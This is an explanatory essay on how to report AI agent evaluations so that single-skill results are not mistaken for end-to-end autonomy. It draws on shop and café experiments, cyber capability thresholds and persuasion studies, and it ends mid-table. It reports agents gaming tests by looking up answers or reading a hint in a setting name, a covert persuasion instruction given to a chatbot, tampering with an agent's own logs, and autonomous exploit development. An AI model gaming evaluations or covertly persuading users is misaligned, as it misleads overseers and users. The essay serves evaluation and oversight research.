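# Reporting standards that separate the component capabilities of AI agents from end-to-end autonomy

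## What an agent is and why its parts are not the whole

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Developers, governments and outside researchers test agents on single skills, such as persuading people or operating a web browser, and on entire jobs. Accounts of AI progress often treat success at single skills as success at the entire job.

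Political influence campaigns show the gap between component capabilities and end-to-end autonomy. A fully autonomous campaign would need convincing text, agents that coordinate, and a way to adjust its message as audiences react. These components exist and are becoming easier to obtain, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms of agents conduct influence operations at scale. Such campaigns may not exist or may have gone undetected, and the existence of the components does not show which is true. Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, account access and local knowledge while models supply volume and translation. They also warn against mistaking coordination for autonomy. For example, a hundred accounts may post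 together because one person wrote their schedule.

### The configured system

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing, repeated as the task goes on. By this definition, a model that answers one question and stops is not an agent, however good the answer. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for added tools and memory, while a broader usage counts everything around the model as harness, including prompts, tools, memory, permissions, retries and stopping rules. The broader usage is more convenient for reporting because any of these things can change a result.

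Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the research on agents, put the point in a formula. A result belongs to a configured system

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to pursue it. People whom the agent's actions affect stand outside U unless they also delegated the work. "Model X can do Y" is therefore shorthand, and sometimes misleading shorthand. Research on coding agents, which the review cites, found that redesigning the commands a model uses to navigate and edit files changes how well it performs, with the model itself held fixed.

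The formula also helps clarify the phrase "more agentic", which Zhu and Cai find people use for at least four different changes: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-running task, and access to a higher-stakes environment. None of these changes implies another. For example, a developer can give powerful credentials to a weak model or give a strong model no means of acting.

### A small shop, taken apart

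Running a small shop involves finding suppliers, answering customers, setting prices and keeping track of stock. Each of these is a *component capability*, which means one skill that a larger job needs, tested by itself. An *end-to-end run* is one attempt at the whole job, from the stated goal to the checked result. *End-to-end autonomy* means completing the whole job with no human contribution after someone has given the goal and the permissions. *Durable operation* also requires the autonomous work to continue through interruptions, errors and changing conditions for a stated period.

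In spring 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month as part of *Project Vend*. The agent had most of the individual skills it needed. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk. It reordered stock that ran low, took up a customer's suggestion of pre-orders, and refused requests for harmful items. The shop still lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Although it could research prices, it quoted prices for metal cubes without doing so and sold them below cost.

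That last failure occurs between two working parts, so a test of either part alone would miss it. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If a job takes ten steps, the agent gets each right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and final, it completes the job about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). An agent that notices and repairs its errors will do better than this, while one whose early error spoils the later steps can do worse.

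A second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described that December, went much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But several parts of the system had changed at once.

| Element | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| M, model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| H, harness | Web search, notes, customer messages, price changes, a simulated email tool | Added a web browser, customer records, purchase costs always in view, reminders, required checks on price and delivery time, and further agents |
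| E, environment | One office shop in San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| U, delegator | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

This does not show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic counted the required checks, which were a change to the harness, among the most effective measures. The shop also gained a second agent, which acted as its chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, which would have looked like a large gain on a test of discounting, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite this agent.

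The improved shop did not have end-to-end autonomy either. Anthropic reported that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Some of this was physical work, such as stacking shelves, which a claim of autonomy could reasonably exclude by defining the job as management only. But staff also stepped in to deal with management mistakes, which no such definition could exclude. In one case the agents were about to agree to a contract for onions that US law forbids, and in another customers had persuaded the shopkeeping agent that one of them was the new chief executive.

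A café in Stockholm is better evidence of durability, because it has stayed open for months. Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge there in April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. In daily operation, it ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order on others, so that sandwiches came off the menu, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs employee suggested that this happened because the agent loses all record of old orders once they drop out of its context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at one time.

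The café's financial results are weaker evidence of the agent's failings than the missed bread orders, because plenty of cafés with human managers also lose money and no one ran a matched café for comparison. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported sales of just over $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

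### Authority, persistence and coupling

Zhu and Cai argue against placing all these systems on one scale of autonomy and use three independent dimensions instead.

*Delegated authority* is which changes an agent may make and whose approval it needs. An agent with little authority only recommends actions. With more, it takes reversible actions that a person approves, and with the most, it acts directly. In its second phase, the office shop's agent could not access a payment interface and had to check with a person before buying. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in 2026, the agent had a corporate card and a budget of $100,000.

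*Temporal persistence* is what survives from one step, interruption or episode to the next. It ranges from a single response, through tasks that can pause and resume, to recurring obligations. *Environmental coupling* is how directly an agent's actions affect things that nobody can reset. The first office shop had an email tool that could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler. The Stockholm agent wrote to real suppliers, often sending several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. It also sent the police a diagram, which they returned for revision. Willison (2026) objected on his blog that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. In the formula, the suppliers and the police belong to E, and U imposed this burden on them.

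A system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained over employees' belongings without consulting the owners once trading had begun, and the deals from one of four parallel runs led to exchanges of real goods. Authority was high and coupling was real. But the experiment was bounded, so it provides evidence of end-to-end autonomy within that market and little evidence about durable operation.

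Zhu and Cai add three boundary rules, each of which blocks a common inference.

1. *A demonstration of capability does not establish a rate of success.* An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on the only attempt anyone makes, so a single success cannot exclude a rate that low. If its developer makes twenty independent attempts and publishes the best, the chance of having a success to publish is about 64%.

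2. *Persistence is several things, and one does not stand in for another.* Conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record, a learned skill and lasting permission to act can each be present without the rest. Andon Market supplies an example. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that the agent there had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was still in storage and the agent was still in charge of the shop. What had lapsed was the use of the one in exercising the other.

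3. *Openness describes what the agent's actions can affect, and has nothing to do with how rich the surroundings look.* A vast generated landscape may run inside a simulator that its operators can reset at will. One short command to a bank's software can move real money.

The rules apply to strong and weak systems alike, and current systems are strong. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though this does not measure how long an agent can run unattended. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Reid and colleagues explain that software is a favourable case because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, which helps in both training and use.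 Agents have lagged at work that depends on judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running a shop involves both kinds of work, which may partly explain why it has proved difficult for agents.

### Who relies on the claims

Safety teams use capability claims to decide how much caution a new model needs. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, relying partly on an estimate of the length of task the model could complete. Errors in such estimates carry over into the judgement of risk. Teams that overestimate a model's capabilities direct scarce attention to dangers that have not arrived, while those that underestimate them leave a dangerous model with safeguards meant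 for a weaker one.

It is easy to understate what agents can do, even in good faith. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on 14 January, when the best measured model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12, with a wide margin of error, and she considered the forecast much too conservative. A business deciding whether to buy an agent could make the same mistake if it concluded from the office shop's first month that agents could not keep a shop in profit. That month tested only one model in a thin harness, and the conclusion was out of date before the year ended. Overstatement harms a buyer more visibly, because a firm that takes "runs the shop" at face value will not budget for the people who step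 in when the agent fails.

A rule written for influence campaigns run by fully autonomous swarms may not cover the hybrid operations that Schroeder and colleagues expect sooner. But if officials dismiss the subject because no autonomous swarm has appeared, they will miss the period when safeguards would be cheapest to build.

Most people hear about these agents through reporters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described the premise of the office shop as an agent running a business "with no human input", which is far from what Anthropic had reported. When the agent at Andon Market recommended dismissing the employee who had been late, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) covered the story, quoting Andon Labs' caution that this was "a single event". Stan reported that the lab's staff had told the agent to look up its attendance policy and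 reconsider the worker's position, and that they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves. Andon Labs was also the legal employer. A reader who learned only that a machine had fired someone would not know whom to hold responsible.

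## Stating a capability claim that evidence can settle

Two people can watch the same month of a shop's trading and disagree about whether "the agent can run a shop autonomously", because the claim doesn't specify which decisions count as running the shop, how much help the agent may have, or how much money it may lose. Financial auditors face the same difficulty with companies' statements about themselves. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking such statements, requires an auditor to ask before starting whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies these preconditions to statements about agents.

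### The parts of an auditable claim

By Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies:

1. the policy that the agent must meet, and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle it, obtainable from named writers;
4. the decision rule that leads from those records to a verdict.

Whoever makes the claim has to specify all four before anyone judges it. "Our agent is safe" doesn't do this, so it fails before an auditor examines any records. The claim has to name who writes the records because a record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. For example, an agent's own note that a person approved an action is weaker evidence than an entry on a server that another team runs.

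An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met the policy. The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish even one genuine violation. It is *supported* only when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" sent by its document agent. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026 under version 3 of a policy called P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a digital permission naming the recipient and the attachment, before the email goes out. Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's log, the authorization server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's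 list of deliveries.

The agent's settings include an approval step but do not show what happened in March, so the claim is undecidable from the settings alone. All three logs agree on one email, which clears only that email. Another email went to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. The server's log for a further email is missing because the firm lost an hour of the log in a storage migration. Zhao calls that email undecidable because the grant may have existed even though no record survives. Finally, the gateway shows four emails, while the agent's log shows three. The agent's log carries valid digital signatures, but these only authenticate the entries it contains and cannot show that it is complete.

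Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a working agent. The point about logs does have some experimental support from a study by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites. They tampered with the log that an agent's harness kept about itself, omitting some events and fabricating others. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 changes, while a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show, caught none.

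### From conduct to capability

Zhao's verdicts fit claims about conduct, where every action in a given period has to comply with a rule. The claim "the agent can do X autonomously" needs some adapting because it combines assertions that evidence settles in different ways.

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do X, while each failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. An agent with a true success rate of 14% will fail twenty independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty, and a better harness might have raised the rate. "Does X dependably" is a claim about a rate, so it needs a stated number of attempts and threshold.

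"Autonomously" is similar to the email claim. It means that nobody contributed after the run began, so one genuine intervention disproves it for that run. Supporting it requires a record of every channel through which a person could have helped, such as messages, approvals, edited files and restarts. A developer can therefore publish an authentic success that shows the agent can do X, but readers can't tell whether it did X autonomously if nobody recorded whether people helped.

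The second phase of Anthropic's office shop shows what the rewriting involves.

| Part of the claim | "The agents run the shop autonomously", rewritten |
|---|---|
| System and policy | The named models and harness versions make every management decision, and no person corrects or approves one |
| Actions and period | All pricing, purchasing, discounts and contracts in one stated month, leaving out physical work such as stacking shelves |
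| Records and writers | Payments, from the payment company; orders, from the suppliers; staff messages and approvals, exported by someone outside the project |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one genuine correction or approval; supported if the staff records are complete and contain none; otherwise undecidable |

Anthropic's own account of staff interventions and purchase checks contradicts the claim. A firm that considers purchase approvals a normal control, rather than a sign of weakness in the agent, can write a version of the claim that permits them, but the wording would have to make clear that this version asserts less. The table also omits profit. An agent can run a shop without human help and still lose money, so a claim that it "runs the shop profitably" needs a second rule that specifies a profit figure.

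### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a claim that a model has reached a capability threshold has direct consequences. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

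A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires it to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers. It must do this for flaws of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and "without human intervention". The attack condition requires it to devise and execute novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

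Both conditions mention autonomy, but they cover different amounts of work. Developing an exploit is one part of a cyberattack. An intruder must also move through a network, avoid detection and achieve the attack's goal. Since either condition is enough for a Critical designation, a reader cannot tell from the label alone how much of an attack the model can carry out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the company's first Critical designation by the model's ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them, which matches the exploit condition. The designation therefore does not mean that OpenAI has shown the model conducting whole attacks on hardened targets, which is what the attack condition covers.

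### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the evidence. In Zhao's terms the claim was undecidable in August, so reporting that OpenAI had found the capability would have been a mistake. Dismissing the statement as empty would also have been wrong, since OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of its actions. A company can reasonably take precautions on less evidence than it would need to assert that a danger is real, provided it says which of the two it is doing.

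Tests differ in which of these statements they can support. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, separates results that would "rule in" a capability from results that would "rule out" one. An easy test is better suited to ruling out. The standard gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has that skill, and a reason to test further.

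OpenAI needed hard tests to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most relevant test, in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard coding harness, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. People gave it a goal, the targets' source code and common research tools. Security experts supervised the runs only to keep them safe and check the results. OpenAI did not allow the experts to offer knowledge or ideas, or to influence the direction of the research.

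Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

These results strongly support the claim that Astra *can* exploit unknown flaws in real, protected software, since one success is enough for that. The operating-system run also comes close to showing that it can do so "without human intervention", at least on OpenAI's account of its own rules. The browser result is harder to classify because, after 29 hours, people examined what Astra had done, found the target too weak and sent a new request. A strict rule would count this as an intervention, while a looser one would count two runs, the second starting from a half-finished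 exploit. Either rule is defensible, but evaluators should choose one before the run, and OpenAI does not state in the system card which it applied.

OpenAI's plain-language summaries also use looser wording than the threshold. They describe Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", where the threshold has "without human intervention". The summaries' description would still be true if a person guided every tenth step, which the threshold's wording rules out.

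The words "many" and "hardened" are harder to test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware in the company's own suites, against 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and in one browser case the test configuration had switched off the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular rated hardest, although seven is a small sample. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 6% of the time, assuming the challenges are independent.

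OpenAI's success against an official browser release may conflict with Irregular's lack of success against fully hardened targets, or the two companies may define "hardened" differently. Readers cannot tell which, because OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of its targets. The cyber threshold also does not define "many" or give a number, though OpenAI was more exact elsewhere in the same system card. It set a threshold of 9.40 for a biology test that asks the model to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Lower scores are better on this test, and Astra scored 13.13.

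The designation was therefore a good reason for stronger safeguards, but no one outside OpenAI and its testing partners can tell whether its claim about "many hardened real-world critical systems" is literally true.

Irregular also provides some evidence on the attack condition, and reports it separately from results on single skills. On self-contained tasks, Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research, 100% in simulated network attacks, and 52% in evading detection. Irregular also tested it on ten scenarios that each required a complete chain of attack steps. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, which shows what it can do, but its average success rate was 59%, which shows how reliably it does it. Neither result settles the attack condition, which requires hardened targets and novel strategies. Results from cyber ranges do not settle it either, unless the simulated networks are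 hardened and attacking them requires novel strategies.

### Withholding dangerous details

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the configurations, because some systems may still have the flaws that Astra found. The more general objection to detailed reporting is that a full description of a dangerous test can help someone misuse the model.

McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation for details too sensitive to publish. The developer leaves these details out of the public report and gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. That body writes a statement about what it saw, which the developer includes in the report. For the Astra tests, an attestation could give the number of targets, confirm which protections were on, and say whether the experts sent the model anything after the opening instruction. None of this information would help an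 attacker. Irregular's report does not provide this attestation because it covers Irregular's own tests, not OpenAI's browser and kernel runs.

With attestation, readers trust a third party instead of the developer, so its value is limited by the access that party had. An institute that reads only a summary written by the developer can attest only to what the summary contains. To attest that nobody helped the agent, it would need the original logs, and preferably a record that the developer's team did not write.

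### What the reporting standards ask for

Few developers write their claims in Zhao's form, so a reader usually has to reconstruct the claim from the developer's published material. Several standards and laws are meant to improve what developers publish.

STREAM is the most detailed of them on single tests. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines for comparison, and the interpretation of results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it first for chemical and biological benchmarks, but they expect it to extend easily to cybersecurity and other fields. Under STREAM, a report on an agent test should state the number of subtasks, the criteria for success, the added software and tools, and the environment in which the agent ran. For full marks, it should also state the limits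 on computing time or on tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. There were seven criteria that none of the three reports met. None gave full details of elicitation, and none said what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Zhao would call that last item the decision rule, without which no result can refute a claim.

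Omitting a smaller detail, such as how a test's answer format affects scores, can also mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers ran their recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but a reader would not have known that the easier format could hide a real difference.

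The exercise is limited because Reed and colleagues scored only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, and had helped to write the standard. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The Astra system card partly supports this, as it names the harness, the reasoning setting and the maximum number of subordinate agents in its expert-led tests.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found even thinner reporting. Its system gathers published results from leaderboards, developers and outside testers, covering 5,816 models and more than 101,000 results, and shows readers what is missing. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were missing in every case. When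 a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

Some of this gap may come from how the system collects data, because developers can describe their settings in documents that no leaderboard copies. Data collection is a less likely explanation for the findings on independence. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, just over half differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Reports by the developer alone were much more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). In the project's guide for policymakers, the EvalEval Coalition advises treating a company's reported score as "a claim, not an audited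 fact".

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) want reports to describe the circumstances of an evaluation, either in a separate document or in a section of an existing model report. The description should include the background, the design choices and the reasons for them, the resources and access the evaluators had, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. These details matter for claims about agents because an outside tester with a week and limited access can fail to find a capability that the model has.

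Three drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offer voluntary guidance on AI evaluation and documentation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 in January 2026. This draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a public comment, notes that the draft covers agent scaffolding, budgets for tokens, time and cost, and stopping conditions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes AI 200-2, a method for designing tests to fit an application rather than a format for reporting them. AI 300-1 offers templates for public documentation, but Zhao points out that it covers only datasets and models and leaves entire systems to future work. Its templates therefore omit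 an agent's approval steps and permissions, even though these help determine what the agent can do.

International guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources on agent reliability, scaffolding and sandboxes.

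The legal provisions are broader and less specific. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers of the most capable models give the European AI Office a model report. It contains their evaluation results, any reports from independent evaluators, their reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions come close to a decision rule. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far third parties took part.

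SB 53 also shows why reports need a separate field for human help. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model committing a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Whether a test result is evidence of that risk depends on what people did during the test, but the law does not require developers to report this.

| Item | Where the documents ask for it | What they leave open |
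|---|---|---|
| Component or whole-task scope | STREAM asks which capability a test measures and how many subtasks an agent faced; Evaluation Cards trace a score to its exact benchmark and metric | Whether the result covers one skill or the whole job |
| Setting | STREAM asks for tools and the execution environment; AI 800-2 covers scaffolding | Whether the systems were live and whether anyone resisted the agent |
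| Human help | No document has a separate item for help during a run | Who intervened, how often and with what effect |
| Duration | STREAM asks for limits on time or tokens; Evaluation Cards flag missing run limits; AI 800-2 covers budgets and stopping conditions | How long the agent actually worked unattended |
| Independence | Evaluation Cards, Audit Cards, the EU Code and SB 53 ask about outside involvement; STREAM asks for attestation of withheld details | Whether outsiders saw the original logs |

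The gap in the row on human help is understandable, because most of these documents grew out of benchmarks in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and nobody can help it. But people can help an agent during a long run, so a developer could meet every standard in the table and still not report enough to settle whether the agent worked "autonomously".

### When a complete form describes a poor test

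Better reporting forms do not guarantee better tests. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can meet their standard even if the test it describes is highly flawed, and Reuel and colleagues say their own measure of completeness reflects "adequacy not rigor". They argue that a full report at least lets outsiders find the flaws. This is true of some flaws, but others do not show up in any field that a developer fills in beforehand.

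Cheating is the clearest example. NIST examined records of its own tests and found that agents had solved some cybersecurity challenges by finding answers or walkthroughs online. On a benchmark that asks agents to fix old software bugs, they could look up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. The testers had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. Even if a report correctly stated the model, tools, network access and score, the score would still overstate the agent's ability to fix bugs.

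A model's memory of its training data can have the same effect. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI warned that prior exposure may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, which is a much better basis for claims about Astra's ability to exploit new flaws.

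A decision rule can deal with part of this by stating in advance what disqualifies a success, such as finding the answer online or using a flaw other than the assigned one. It can also require a comparison with a trivial method. Zhao describes a benchmark for detecting agents that have more privileges than their tasks need. On one of its data sources, a method based only on the order in which privileges were listed got a perfect score, so a high score there does not show that a detector can assess privileges.

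Other flaws appear only when someone reads the transcripts. OpenAI tested whether models could pick out the one protein in a set of five that would bind to a target. It didn't tell them that only one would bind, but some versions of the model worked this out from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

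## Testing components: persuasion, tool use and division of roles

To test one skill by itself, researchers have to supply everything else the job would need. In a persuasion experiment, they recruit and pay an audience. In a test of tool use, they provide working tools and a clear goal. In a test of several agents, they usually choose the number of agents and how those agents communicate. An agent doing the whole job would have to manage these things itself, so a report on a component should list what the researchers supplied as well as the score.

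### Persuasion

A sound test of persuasion randomly assigns people to talk with a persuader or have a neutral conversation, and asks their opinion before and after. To support a claim that AI persuades better than people, the test also needs skilled human persuaders with time to prepare and a reason to try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) met these conditions in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

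The AI models moved ratings about 13 points further than a neutral conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters fell short of the AI even though all 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

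Speed seems to explain much of this lead. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. These limits changed the harness without making the models any weaker, so a statement that "model X out-persuades champions" omits a condition the result depends on.

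Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared by about four and a half months, when the researchers offered participants a new bonus.

These experiments support the claim that leading AI models, when free to write long replies at machine speed, change the opinions of paid participants in text conversations more than expert humans do. They don't show how AI would compare with a persuader the audience already knows, how well it would persuade in speech, or how often people would have such conversations without being paid.

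Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations that researchers had not set up. They recruited American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, participants in one of these two groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

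The open conversation raised support for the side it argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument raised it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and the covert campaign by 0.034, which was only just distinguishable from zero. (The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 points in the British experiments. They count people who came to support one side, while the British figure is an average movement along a scale.)

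People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the gap did not arise because one group was more stubborn. In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues found that both models behind the chatbot could substantially shift opinions on basic income in a single conversation, so the gap was not due to an inability to argue the case either.

The subject seldom came up, but this explains only part of the gap. About 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page partway through. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had each moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51), more than five times the actual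 shift.

The covert conversations also contained much less persuasion. The chatbot was supposed to mention basic income in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, and typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Forgetting may also have reduced the covert effect, because people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a covert one. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, though these people were not a random group. More exposure didn't clearly increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most such chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

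A forecast that multiplied the effect of one open conversation by the number of users would therefore have been about ten times too high, and one that counted only the users reached would still have been about five times too high. So the British results cannot predict the effect of a covert campaign, because they measure what happens after a long conversation about the right subject has started, and a campaign would first have to start that conversation.

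Covert persuasion could have an effect larger than one point, however. Velez and colleagues deliberately used a restrained instruction, and a company could train a model to persuade or have it raise politics more often. Pushing harder would also put users off, since even the restrained version led them to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. The result supports a claim only about one hidden instruction, on one little-discussed policy, over eight weeks.

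### Tool use

An agent uses a tool when it calls outside software, such as a customer database or a calendar. Researchers can score each call separately, checking whether the agent chose a suitable tool and filled in the right details, but this doesn't show which mistakes made the agent fail the task. Scoring only the final outcome shows how often the agent fails, but not why.

Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, examined the parts of an agent's work while still scoring it on the final outcome. They split each turn into three decisions. In planning, the agent decides whether to search for tools, use one or finish. In selection, it picks a tool from those it has found, and in execution, it fills in the details of the call. They had Claude Opus 5.5 make all three decisions on 600 simulated business tasks in six fields, such as sales and finance. Then they gave one decision at a time to a weaker model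 and counted how many tasks the agent still completed.

| Decision given to the weaker model | Tasks completed with Claude Haiku 5.5 in that part | Tasks completed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in that part |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus throughout) | 33% | 33% |
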